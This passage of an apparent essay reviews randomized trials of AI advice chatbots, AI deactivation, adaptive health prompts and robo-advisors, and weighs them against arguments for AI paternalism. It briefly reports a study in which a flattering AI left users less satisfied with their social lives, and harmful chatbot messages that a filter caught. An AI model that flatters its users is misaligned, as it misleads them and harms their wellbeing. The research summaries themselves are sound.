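These tests also can't show that an AI system is better informed than the user. They treat the person's own answer as the standard, so a twin can at best match it, apart from smoothing out noise. The tests can show that a system has more information about someone than a legislator or a stranger would, and on familiar questions the best systems clearly do. To compare the AI with the user, researchers could ask people who are about to change jobs how satisfied they expect to be in a year, have the AI make the same forecast, and check both against what people later report. If the AI's forecasts were more accurate, it would have shown foresight that the users lacked. Researchers would still need a randomized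 trial to find out whether acting on its advice left people better off.

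## Randomized trials of AI advice and AI use

In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets an intervention, so a later difference between the groups is good evidence of what the intervention did. In several trials, people talked to an AI system about their lives, and in another, people stopped using AI. The welfarist case for paternalism requires that AI influence leave people better off. These trials test that, but they don't test what would happen if an AI overruled people, because participants could always ignore its suggestions.

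### Twenty minutes of personal advice

The trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, is the closest to Sunstein's argument because it varied how much personal information the AI had. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues describe it in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). A representative sample of 2,302 UK residents each picked health, careers or relationships, answered questions about their own situation, and then talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The control group talked about hobbies. The other eight groups got advice on their chosen topic, and the model's setup varied in three ways: whether its instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete actions, and whether it had the participant's demographic details and survey answers. Two to three weeks later, about 95 percent of participants reported what they had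 done and how they felt.

Of the people who got personal advice, 75.6 percent said they had followed it, compared with 59.5 percent of those who talked about hobbies. But the people who got personal advice didn't end up with better well-being. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one score, on which one unit is roughly a standard deviation. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, perhaps because talking about problems is less pleasant than talking about hobbies. At follow-up the difference was −0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so any average benefit over talking about hobbies was probably small. The share of people whose symptoms of anxiety or depression became noticeably worse was similar across the groups, at between 6 and 8 percent.

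People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, by 0.11 at follow-up. But people who followed the advice also improved more in the hobby group, where the advice was unrelated to anyone's problems. People who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

Personal data was the only one of the three settings that reliably changed how many people followed the advice, from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. It also raised well-being at follow-up by 0.05, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.08. But people who got personalized advice were no better off than the hobby group, even though they were 18 percentage points more likely to follow the advice they got. This is a difficulty for the view that an adviser's influence benefits people if the adviser knows enough about them.

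The comparison between the advice groups supports Sunstein more. If following advice caused the whole 0.11 improvement, four extra followers in every hundred people would raise the average by less than 0.005, a tenth of the gain from personal data. Most of that gain must therefore have another source, possibly that the advice fitted people better. Those who followed personalized advice also rated it slightly more helpful than those who followed generic advice. The effect is small but in the direction he would predict.

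Participants in the trial followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, and 62 percent followed it even when their problem was very severe. Sunstein relies on people to opt out of advice that doesn't suit them, but this protects them less if they are no more careful when more is at stake. The participants may have been right to follow the advice, since it was rarely unsafe. A filter also replaced harmful messages before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 participants, about 1 percent, would have received at least one.

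These results come from a single session with a model released in May 2024, using personal data from a short questionnaire. An assistant that could draw on months of conversations might give much better advice, or it might only be much more persuasive. Participants also reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, which could mean something as minor as trying a new recipe. General well-being after three weeks is a poor measure of some kinds of advice, since someone who had received excellent advice about changing careers would probably still be in the old job.

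### Longer trials with memory

Two trials have tested whether an AI that remembers its users benefits them more. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the model had access to their earlier chats. These participants noticed, rating its memory at 84 out of 100 on average, against 33 in the other group. But memory made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health.

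The same trial randomized what people talked about. Those assigned emotional and personal topics came to rely on the AI about 9 points out of 100 more than those assigned government policy, and their emotional health was slightly worse at the end of the month, by 0.06 standard deviations. As in the UK advice trial, the AI influenced people more when they talked about their own lives, but it didn't benefit them more.

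Google DeepMind's trial used a more recent setup, and its results on influence conflict with the UK ones. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had a summary of a long intake survey, another's had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's had no personal information. After the first session, people in both personalized groups reported being roughly 0.4 standard deviations less ready to take the chatbot's advice.

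That result undermines the UK finding less than it seems to. In the first session, the chatbot with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on. It differed from the ordinary one only in its instructions about how to personalize, so those instructions, not personal data, must have put people off. The survey group also partly caught up over the five days. Akbulut and colleagues asked about advice right after each conversation, whereas Luettgau and colleagues asked weeks later what people had done. People may find a chatbot presumptuous for mentioning their divorce in its second message and still end up using its advice.

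Neither form of personalization changed how useful people found the chatbot, how much they regretted what they had shared, or how capable they felt of handling their lives. Both trials gave the AI fairly little information about its users, either a few weeks of short chats or a survey summary. They are evidence against the idea that even a little memory makes an assistant better for its users, but weaker evidence about an assistant that also has their bank records and sleep data.

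### Trials that found benefits

Apps designed to improve well-being have had better results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot asks how users feel and suggests activities such as writing in a journal or paying someone a compliment. The trial randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American colleges to use the app for six weeks or join a waitlist. By the end, the app group reported 0.33 standard deviations more positive emotion. Their loneliness fell faster than the waitlist group's, and their resilience and sense of belonging rose. Depression, anxiety, stress and negative emotion didn't change detectably.

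There are reasons to be cautious about the size of these benefits. The p-values for the main positive results all lie between 0.02 and 0.05, which is weak evidence when a trial measures so many outcomes. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares, though colleagues without such ties recruited the students and collected the data. Most importantly, the waitlisted students had nothing new to do, so the app group might have improved because they felt supported or expected to improve, as Cachia and colleagues acknowledge.

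*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a larger, longer and harder-to-discount trial of 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe psychological distress. Over six months, access to an AI-powered mental health app improved their mental health by 0.3 standard deviations, and they also slept better and missed less work. A single conversation may also help with a specific problem. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that one session with a chatbot reduced distress compared with only filling in a survey. The study followed up after seven days.

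These results contradict any general claim that talking to AI doesn't improve people's lives. They give less support to the argument from personal knowledge, because the women in Mexico were already distressed, and advice on sleep or anxious thoughts is useful to most people in that position. A good generic program might have helped them nearly as much.

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, show how much the measured benefit of an AI coach can depend on what it is compared with. They asked 517 employed adults to set three career goals. Some had no help, some first answered written questions about their background and priorities, and some first discussed the same topics with an AI coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Two weeks later, the 323 people in the final analysis rated their progress from 1 to 7.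 The averages were 3.02 with no help, 3.34 with the questions and 3.45 with the coach.

A list of questions on a screen achieved about three quarters of the AI coach's advantage over the first group, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. With only the first and last groups, the trial would have been a success for AI coaching. The coach's clearest effect was to make people feel more accountable for their goals, which a coach can do without any special insight into the person.

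Progress towards a goal is also different from having the right goal. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues in which students, and later a national online sample, reflected on their careers for ten days, either with a GPT-4o chatbot or in a written journal. The chatbot group ended up less committed to their career plans. That could lead the law graduate who might prefer teaching to a better life, but it could be a loss for someone with a sound plan, and measuring commitment doesn't show which has happened.

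Average results may conceal opposite effects on different people. The review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) describes a trial of AI business advice in which entrepreneurs who were already doing well benefited, while the revenue and profit of weaker performers fell. The stronger performers tended to act on advice specific to their business, and the weaker ones on generic recommendations. This fits McCord's expectation that the damage would be unequal. It is a particular problem for welfarists because the people who chose badly on their own also chose badly among the AI's suggestions. The trial gives no reason to think that the AI would have picked the right suggestions if it had chosen for them, as a paternalist might propose.

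### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of AI by having 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day give up AI assistants. Half gave them up for fourteen days and half for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from other devices.

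The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person and reported more social support, but didn't spend detectably more or less time working. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. These effects are small. With a difference of 0.10, a randomly chosen person from the fourteen-day group would be less lonely than one from the other group only about 53 percent of the time. Mood and broader well-being didn't change.

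Few of these people had been using AI for company, and only about 3 percent of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes, or brainstormed with colleagues, when they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. If that explains the result, an assistant could give excellent answers to every question and still leave its user worse off in one way, by removing a reason to talk to other people. Most users would probably overlook this loss, which would make it an internality.

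At the later follow-up, the fourteen-day group also felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 standard deviations each. McCord would expect this, but the results reflect how people felt rather than how well they judged, and neither difference was significant when the two weeks ended. About 30 percent of participants were missing by then.

Uneven dropout complicates the main result too. By the end of the two weeks, 26 percent of the one-day group had left the study, compared with 14 percent of the fourteen-day group. If those who left the one-day group were its less lonely members, the benefit of giving up AI would look larger than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for dropout, though no adjustment can fully rule out this bias. Participants also knew which group they were in, and the fourteen-day group could earn an $80 bonus while the others could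 earn less than $6. Finally, the trial admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded those who value it most and might have suffered most without it.

### What each comparison measures

The trials disagree less than their headlines suggest, because each compares AI with something different.

| The comparison group | Example | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|---|
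| Waits for the app | Cachia and colleagues | Everything that comes with the app, including attention and hope |
| Does a similar exercise without AI | Schimpf and colleagues | What the AI conversation adds to the exercise |
| Talks to the AI about something else | Luettgau and colleagues | What personal advice adds to talking to an AI |
| Uses the same AI without personal data | Kirk and colleagues | What the data adds |
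| Gives up AI for only a day | Zhao and colleagues | What regular users gain or lose by stopping for longer |

Suppose that spending twenty minutes thinking about your week raises your well-being by 0.2, whether you do it with an AI, in a notebook or on a walk. A trial comparing an AI journal with a waitlist would show a benefit of 0.2, and a trial comparing it with a paper journal would show none. Suppose also that people who use the AI every day see less of their friends, which lowers their well-being by 0.3. A deactivation trial would then show that they were 0.1 better off without the AI, and all three results would be correct.

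The relevant comparison depends on what alternative is available. For a student who would otherwise have no support, the waitlist result matters, since a benefit that comes from attention is still a benefit. For a college deciding whether to pay for an app, the question is whether a free workbook would do as well. The hobby comparison in the UK trial could hide a benefit, because if any friendly conversation with an AI made people happier, both groups would gain and the trial would show no difference. But well-being in both groups had returned roughly to where it started by the follow-up, so there is little sign of a hidden lasting benefit.

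A deactivation trial is the least informative about advice, because it removes coding help, translations, recipes and career tips all at once. It also measures the effect of stopping, which may differ from the effect of never having started. The results may also depend on the trial's length, since someone who loses an assistant for two weeks can enjoy the extra conversations at work and put off a tax return that would be overdue after a year.

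Sunstein's argument depends on comparing the same AI with and without personal data, and the evidence is thinnest for that comparison. The gain was 0.05 after one conversation in the UK trial, and there was no detectable gain after four weeks with memory.

### A trial that could settle more

A better trial would vary the assistant's access to personal data and its steering separately. Some participants would have an assistant with their full history, and others would have one with only a profile of a typical user. Within each group, half would get an assistant that answered questions and listed options neutrally, and half would get one that also set defaults, reordered options and added delays for their own good. The trial would then show whether steering helps more when the AI has the data. If steering helped just as much without the data, a uniform nudge would be enough, and better information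 would have added nothing to the case for paternalism.

Such a trial would need about 12,800 people in each of the four groups, or about 51,000 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that personal data adds 0.05 standard deviations to the benefit of steering. If researchers also measured everyone's well-being beforehand, and the first and last measurements had a correlation of 0.8, about 4,600 people per group would be enough.

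A trial of AI advice should last at least a year, so that people have time to change jobs or regret not doing so. Its outcomes should include money, health and time with friends as well as reported well-being. An assistant that flattered its users could also affect the results. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that people were less satisfied with their social lives after three weeks with a flattering AI than after three weeks with a neutral one.

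Relying on volunteers creates a further difficulty, because help may work better when people want it. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other. Those who wanted the AI and got it felt more empathy from their partner than people who talked to a human did. Those who wanted a human but got the AI didn't, although a separate model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic in both groups. Five minutes with the AI also changed people's preferences. Afterwards, 70 percent of those who had talked to it chose an AI for future conversations of this kind, compared with 46 percent of those who had talked to a human.

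A trial of steering could borrow this design. Researchers would ask all participants at the start whether they wanted an assistant that steered them, randomize them regardless of their answer, and report the results separately for those who said no. A welfarist who wants to override refusals needs evidence about the people who refuse, which an average over willing users can't provide. The trial would still miss the most unwilling people, because they wouldn't agree to take part.

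## Trials of phone prompts timed to the user's situation

Some programs, called just-in-time adaptive interventions, already use current data from a phone, a wearable or short questionnaires to decide when and how to prompt the user. For example, one might suggest a walk to someone who has been sitting for an hour. This isn't paternalism in the strict sense, because people sign up for the prompts and can ignore them. But the program picks the moment without asking, for the sake of the user's health. These programs are the closest thing to working AI paternalism that people have consented to, and their trials help to show whether current knowledge of someone's situation makes an intervention more useful.

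### One afternoon with a walking app

Rosa has high blood pressure and has installed an app to help her walk more. She wants a healthier heart in ten years, but the app can't measure that from day to day, so it aims at a proxy, the number of steps she takes in the half hour after a prompt. *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* (van Genugten, Thong and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework in which her heart health would be the distant outcome and the extra steps would be the near outcome.

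At one o'clock the app reaches a decision point, a time when it may send a prompt. Rosa is driving to a client, so it sends nothing. By the next decision point, at four o'clock, her wristband has counted 3,200 steps and her phone's location shows that she is in her office. These facts are tailoring variables, the information the app bases its choice on. A decision rule uses them to select one of several intervention options, such as suggesting a walk, reminding her to plan one, or sending nothing.

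The protocol for an app called JustWalk, *Advancing Understanding of Just-in-Time States for Supporting Physical Activity (Project JustWalk JITAI)*, sets three conditions for sending a prompt: need, opportunity and receptivity. Suppose Rosa's goal is 6,000 steps between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. By 4 p.m., three quarters of that time has gone but she has taken fewer than 4,500 steps, so she needs a prompt. An algorithm estimates an 80 percent chance that she could walk in the next three hours, so she has an opportunity. She hasn't had many notifications lately, so she is probably receptive. The app therefore sends her one of its 50 messages.

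The JustWalk design also compares this full rule with two rules that each drop one condition, and with prompts sent at random times. If the full rule led to no more walking than random timing, the extra knowledge would have been useless for timing the prompts.

### Randomizing each prompt

Researchers often test these apps in a micro-randomized trial, which randomizes each participant many times, once at each moment when the app could send a prompt. In the first trial of an app called HeartSteps, 44 healthy but sedentary adults wore a step-counting wristband for six weeks. According to *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* (2019), the app could send each of them a suggestion at five points in the day, from the morning commute to after dinner. It sent nothing if the person was driving or already walking, and otherwise sent a suggestion with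 a probability of 0.6. Half of the suggestions proposed a walk, and half proposed a way to break up sitting, such as standing up. According to *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021), the designers originally planned two suggestions a day but raised the average to three so that people would be likely to see at least two.

A participant who was always available would have had 210 decision points, about 126 with a suggestion and 84 without. The trial largely compares different moments in the same person's life, so with 44 people it can detect effects that an ordinary trial of that size would miss.

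| Type of suggestion | Extra steps in the next half hour, six-week average | Extra steps at the start of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Either type | 35 (14%) | 167 (66%) |
| Walking | 59 (24%) | 271 (107%) |
| Breaking up sitting | No detectable effect | – |

The overall average was not quite statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = .06), though the average for walking suggestions was (p = .02). Walking 35 steps takes about twenty seconds at an ordinary pace, so if Rosa spent ten seconds reading each message, the interruption would last half as long as the extra walking.

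The effect also faded. If it fell in a straight line from 167 steps and averaged 35 over the six weeks, it would have reached zero during the fourth week. People may have got used to the messages, or they may have learned all they could from the early ones.

The design can miss or exaggerate benefits. If owning the app made Rosa walk more all day, her steps would rise after both prompted and unprompted decision points, and the comparison would miss the increase. But if a prompt at four o'clock led her to take the walk she would otherwise have taken at six, that walk would count as a gain.

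### Whether prompts build a habit

In *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, Qian (2025) used the HeartSteps data to estimate how suggestions in the first five weeks affected walking in the sixth, and found no detectable average effect. Early suggestions seemed to matter more than later ones, even though they came longer before the sixth week. The trial was small and could easily have missed a modest effect on walking habits.

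Qian also gives a simple model of how prompts can wear people out. Suppose each prompt adds *a* steps to Rosa's eventual daily walking, but every two prompts in a row take away *c* steps because she tires of them. If the app prompts her at each decision point with probability *f*, a given prompt has another just before it with probability *f* and another just after it with probability *f*. On average, then,

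effect of one more prompt = *a* − 2*cf*

Suppose *a* and *c* are both 10 steps. If the app prompts her a fifth of the time, one more prompt adds 6 steps. If it prompts her half the time, one more adds nothing, and at four fifths it subtracts 6. So two trials can reach opposite conclusions about the same message if one prompts people rarely and the other prompts them often.

The next HeartSteps trial, described in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026), is for 150 cardiac patients and aims to keep them active over the long term rather than to increase their immediate step counts.

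### How an algorithm learns when to prompt

Later versions of HeartSteps replaced the fixed probability with a reinforcement learning algorithm. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*. The algorithm estimates how much a prompt would help in the user's current situation and how uncertain that estimate is. It then sends the prompt with a probability that matches the estimated chance that sending will help.

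Suppose the algorithm estimates that a prompt at four o'clock on a working day gives Rosa 40 extra steps, with a standard deviation of 50. The chance that the true effect is above zero is about 79 percent, so the algorithm sends the prompt 79 percent of the time. After some weeks in which these prompts achieve little, its estimate might be −10 with a standard deviation of 30, and it would send them only 37 percent of the time. It keeps sending some because the estimate might be wrong, and correcting it requires data from more prompts.

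The algorithm in *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) also accounts for how a prompt can make later ones less effective. If the designers treated each prompt as reducing future responsiveness by 20 steps, Rosa's initial 79 percent would fall to about 66 percent.

Such an algorithm can appear to have learned more about its users than it has. Step counts vary a great deal from one half hour to the next, so chance alone can make it look as if Rosa responds best on weekdays. *Did we personalize?* (2023) develops a check for this, using data on 91 HeartSteps users. Researchers rerun the algorithm on simulated users whose response doesn't depend on the circumstances, and see how often equally striking patterns appear.

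What an algorithm learns about one group may also not apply to another. Xu and colleagues found that HeartSteps participants in Seattle walked most around midday. Those in a later trial in Southern California, which began after the pandemic started, walked most in the early morning and late afternoon, possibly because more of them worked partly from home.

That later trial, HeartSteps II, lasted a year for each participant. De La Torre, El Mistiri and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior*, modelled ten of its participants individually. For all ten, each extra message in a day was associated with an estimated 13 to 26 more page views in the app. Associations with walking were less consistent, and the effects of temperature and of feeling busy differed from person to person. These ten had unusually complete data, so they were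 probably more engaged than most participants. Still, the results suggest that a message can reliably get people to open an app without reliably getting them to walk.

### The largest trial of learned prompts

Google, which owns Fitbit, ran a much larger trial. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, randomized 13,463 Fitbit users for 60 days and analysed the 7,711 who met the step limit and had enough data. A control group got no prompts, while people in the other three groups got one message a day from the same collection, on themes such as planning or ability. For one group, the app picked the theme and time at random. For another, it favoured themes that matched the obstacles to exercise the person had reported in a survey. For the third, an algorithm learned from results and was designed to raise each person's steps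 over the next 24 hours relative to their usual level.

| Learned prompts compared with | Extra daily steps, first month | Extra daily steps, second month |
|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 296 | 210 |
| Random prompts | 218 | 147 |
| Prompts matched to reported obstacles | 238 | 135 |

All three differences were statistically significant in the first month. In the second month, only the comparison with no prompts was significant, and it wasn't among the four comparisons the researchers had named as primary. None of those four was significant. An extra 210 steps is about two minutes of walking, nearly 4 percent of what participants did before the trial. Lee and colleagues note that small increases could still matter across a large population if they last.

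The prompts that matched people's reported obstacles did no better than random ones. This counts against the idea that personal information makes interventions work, since the app used what people had said about themselves. Judging by users' comments, one reason may be that messages about opportunities to walk often depended on stairs or pavements that users didn't have nearby. The survey had recorded whether people lacked opportunities, but not what their streets were like.

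The learning algorithm used survey answers, recent step counts and past reactions, and it seemed to do better. But some of its advantage may have come from learning what works for people in general. Compared with random selection, it sent 10 percent more messages about ability, one of the best-liked themes, and 7 percent more evening messages. A company could make both changes for everyone without knowing anything about any individual. To measure the value of personal knowledge, the trial would have needed another group that got the messages and times that worked best on average.

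*NudgeRank* (2024), which also compared prompts with no prompts, reports effects of a similar size from a health program in Singapore. Over twelve weeks, people who received algorithmically chosen prompts took about 6 percent more daily steps than those who received none. The difference was 2 percent among people who were also in a nutrition program.

In a more recent trial, prompts had no detectable short-term effect on physical activity or salt choices. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 287 Americans with high blood pressure over six months, with 187,517 randomized decision points. Messages encouraging activity changed steps in the next hour by 1 percent (interval −2 to 4 percent). Messages about salt nearly doubled use of the app in the next hour, but had no detectable effect on the low-salt choices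 people reported over the next day. The messages took account of the weather, the time of day and each person's mobility, but the app didn't wait until the person was sitting still. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against tailored wording than against good timing.

### What the meta-analyses found

von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr (2025) combined trials of prompts for mental health in *Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions for improving mental health and psychological well-being*. Their 23 studies had 2,563 participants. The average benefit over a control group was small, at g = 0.15, where g is the difference between groups in standard deviations, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.26.

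Only eight of the 23 programs adapted to the user's state at the time. The rest used simpler triggers, such as fixed times of day. The average is therefore weak evidence of how well adaptive prompts work, and it could be too low for the best of them.

The evidence was weaker for positive well-being, such as feeling good and functioning well, than for symptoms of anxiety and depression. The effect was 0.21 for symptoms (interval 0.10 to 0.31) and 0.03 for well-being (interval −0.19 to 0.25), though this difference could be due to chance (p = .15). Still, the results give little support to a welfarist who hopes that these programs improve ordinary lives as well as relieve distress.

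Von Lützow and colleagues also report much larger benefits at follow-up, of 0.92 after one month and 0.45 after three to six. These figures compare treated people with themselves before the program, without a control group. Such comparisons can be misleading, because people tend to look for help when they feel unusually bad, and many would have improved anyway. In another trial, 23 patients who had undergone weight-loss surgery took 1,866 more steps a day than before the program, but the randomized prompts had no detectable effect on their steps.

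A 2020 meta-analysis by Wang and Miller had found moderate to large effects, even against other treatments, partly because it covered different health problems, including weight loss and smoking. Reviewers have also assessed different interventions under the same label, as Hsu, Whelan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalized interventions for behaviour change*. Some count only programs that respond to sensors without the user's involvement, while others include almost any tailored message.

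Small trials may have inflated the earlier estimate as well. Of the 62 programs Hsu and colleagues reviewed, 44 came from studies designed mainly to test whether the program was workable and acceptable. With 20 people in each group, an effect has to exceed about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If researchers and journals tend to publish significant results, the published small trials will show large effects even where the true effect is small.

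The evidence on exercise programs is similarly uncertain. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, found 37 studies with 6,939 participants, but only four randomized trials reported enough data to be combined. The average gain was 534 steps a day, with an interval from −79 to 1,147. Individual results ranged from 1,327 more steps than with an educational video to 202 fewer than with a plain step-counting app. They conclude that it is unclear whether adaptive programs improve on simple apps enough to justify their cost.

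Some studies in their review are more encouraging. Office workers in Qatar broke up their sitting after 53 percent of prompts that took account of context and 20 percent of fixed ones, though the study didn't randomize who got which. In a micro-randomized trial with 76 Swiss couples, adaptive messages added about 11 minutes of moderate or vigorous exercise a day for the person who received them. Knowing someone's situation may therefore help considerably in some settings, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

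### An AI coach against human coaches

The control groups in most of these trials got little or no help, but a trial published in *JAMA* in 2025 compared an AI program with human coaches. Mathioudakis and colleagues randomly referred 368 overweight American adults with prediabetes (blood sugar high enough to put them at risk of diabetes) to one or the other for a year. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* describes the AI program as an app with a connected scale, lessons, personalized recommendations and adaptive notifications. The human coaches worked remotely and followed the standard American diabetes prevention program.

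Participants succeeded if they reached a target for weight loss, for a smaller weight loss combined with exercise, or for lower blood sugar. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reports that 31.7 percent of the AI group and 31.9 percent of the human-coached group succeeded. The AI program could still have been up to about 8 percentage points worse, which was within the margin the researchers had accepted in advance.

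*AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* also reports that 93 percent of people referred to the AI program started it, compared with 83 percent for the human coaches, and that 64 percent finished, compared with 50 percent. Yet this didn't lead to more successes. Perhaps the app retained less committed people whom a weekly appointment would have put off, or perhaps the coaches did more for those who stayed.

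This is the best result for an AI helper among these trials, because the AI program matched a demanding alternative on medically important outcomes. An AI coach is also available at any hour and could reach people who have no human coach. But the trial had no group without coaching, so it can't show by itself how much either program helped. It also didn't vary how much the app knew about its users. The app may have succeeded by weighing people regularly and reminding them of advice that suits nearly everyone with prediabetes.

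### Knowing the moment and knowing the person

Sensors can detect things that people overlook or prefer not to mention. Van Genugten and colleagues describe a program for people with bulimia in which a glucose sensor takes a reading every five minutes. An algorithm uses the readings to infer when the wearer has been fasting, bingeing or purging, and can then send a reminder to eat regularly. The program accompanies weekly therapy, where the therapist would otherwise depend on what the patient remembers and is willing to report. Mill's claim that outsiders know less than the person does is weaker in a case like this than it was when he made it in 1859.

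Most of these programs have far less information. Hsu and colleagues found that 55 percent of the programs they reviewed relied entirely on users' own reports. *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations* (Guan, 2026) found mostly self-reports and simple thresholds in 61 programs for people aged 10 to 25. Their small effects therefore don't show that rich data would be useless. An assistant that combined sensors with months of conversation might choose better moments and better messages, though the PEARL results suggest that its advantage over a good uniform message could be modest.

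Better prompts would still target a short-term outcome, which can improve while the long-term one stays the same. In the hypertension trial that Golbus and colleagues analysed, the whole program, which included messages, goal setting and feedback, raised activity by 489 steps a day and reduced salt intake. But it didn't lower blood pressure more than giving people a blood pressure monitor and a smartwatch did. The extra walking may have had other benefits, but if participants expected lower blood pressure, the step count would have misled them about the program's success.

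Users' approval can also mislead. In PEARL's exit survey, 78 percent of those who had received learned prompts said they would recommend the prompts to friends or family, compared with 74 percent of those who had received random prompts and 49 percent of the control group, who had received none. Only about 28 percent of participants answered the survey, and they probably liked the idea more than those who did not answer.

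If Rosa ignores the four o'clock message, the app records a failed prompt. She may have forgotten her goal, or she may be finishing a report so she can collect her daughter at five. Her location, step count and pulse would be the same in both cases. More data on when she walks would help the app find moments when she is more likely to get up, but the app would have to ask her to find out whether getting up at four would have been better for her than finishing the report.

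## Studies of robo-advisors and AI financial advice

Saving and investing are a favourable test for the welfarist, because outsiders can identify mistakes unusually clearly. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people pass up matching contributions from their employers and fail to refinance mortgages when it would save them money. Outcomes can be measured in returns, fees and the size of a pension pot. Life cycle theory, a standard account of good advice, recommends saving while earnings are high, drawing on the savings in retirement or after losing a job, spreading investments widely, and usually holding less in shares with age.

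The theory doesn't settle how much to hold in shares, because that depends partly on how much someone minds risk, which is a matter of taste. But a person who owns shares in only one or two companies takes on extra risk without earning higher returns on average. Hardly anyone would want that, so poor diversification is close to a mistake by any plausible standard.

### From questionnaire to portfolio

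*Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024) describes how a robo-advisor works, using the American company Wealthfront as an example. New clients answer questions about their age, income, savings and background, and about how they would make some hypothetical investment decisions. The software converts the answers into one of 20 risk scores, each of which corresponds to one mix of ten funds that hold shares, bonds, property and commodities. It then buys the funds, and when market movements shift the mix, it buys and sells to restore it (rebalancing).

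Economists have studied four services that leave different amounts to the client.

| Service | Choosing the portfolio | Adjusting it later |
|---|---|---|
| An Indian brokerage's optimizer | Suggests trades, which the client can place with one click | Does nothing until the client uses it again |
| A French service for workplace savings | Proposes a portfolio, which the saver can accept or reject | Sends an alert, which the saver can ignore |
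| Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services | Proposes a plan, which a human adviser explains and the client accepts | Checks every quarter and trades automatically |
| Wealthfront | Sets the portfolio from the questionnaire | Trades automatically |

Clients agreed to the automatic trades, so none of these services is strictly paternalistic. Without that agreement, the trades would be at the top of the scale of AI paternalism, alongside swapping the ramen for soup.

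These services also use little information about each client. Vanguard's software assigns each client to one of five investment paths, and Wealthfront gives the same portfolio to everyone with the same score. Any benefits therefore come from a sound general method with modest tailoring.

### What investors gained

The Indian optimizer takes a client's existing shares and up to 15 other widely traded ones, and uses three years of prices to find the mix with the highest Sharpe ratio. This ratio measures the return above that of a safe investment for each unit of volatility, or risk. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, found that the optimizer's effects depended on how diversified clients already were.

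After using the brokerage's free tool, clients who had held only one or two stocks roughly doubled that number. Their portfolios became less volatile and performed better relative to the market. Clients who had held more than ten stocks ended up with slightly fewer, traded more and earned no better returns. Trading fees rose significantly only among clients who were already diversified, so the brokerage earned more from clients who had gained little from the tool.

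Some well-known biases also weakened. Investors' tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen shrank by about 30 percent, though their tendency to buy shares that had just gone up shrank by only about 1 percent. Some of the improvement may have come from the software's own trades, which don't have these biases, and clients may not have learned to trade better by themselves.

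A bigger problem is that people choose when to use such a tool. A man who inherits money and resolves to manage it properly might try the optimizer that week, but he might have diversified without it. Anyone comparing his portfolio before and after would attribute the effect of his resolution to the optimizer.

To deal with this, D'Acunto and colleagues used days on which the brokerage's human advisers phoned clients to promote the optimizer. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who missed the call. Users' biases still fell, and those with few stocks still bought more, but their portfolio risk no longer fell. The comparison is weakened by leaving out clients who answered but weren't interested, since everyone in the first group was willing to use the optimizer, while the group that missed the call included people who would have refused.

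The Vanguard study is much larger. Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, followed more than 55,000 people who had managed their own investments and then signed up between 2015 and 2017. Their portfolios changed a great deal:

| Share of the portfolio in | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Index funds, which track a whole market | 46% | 81% |
| International funds | 11% | 31% |
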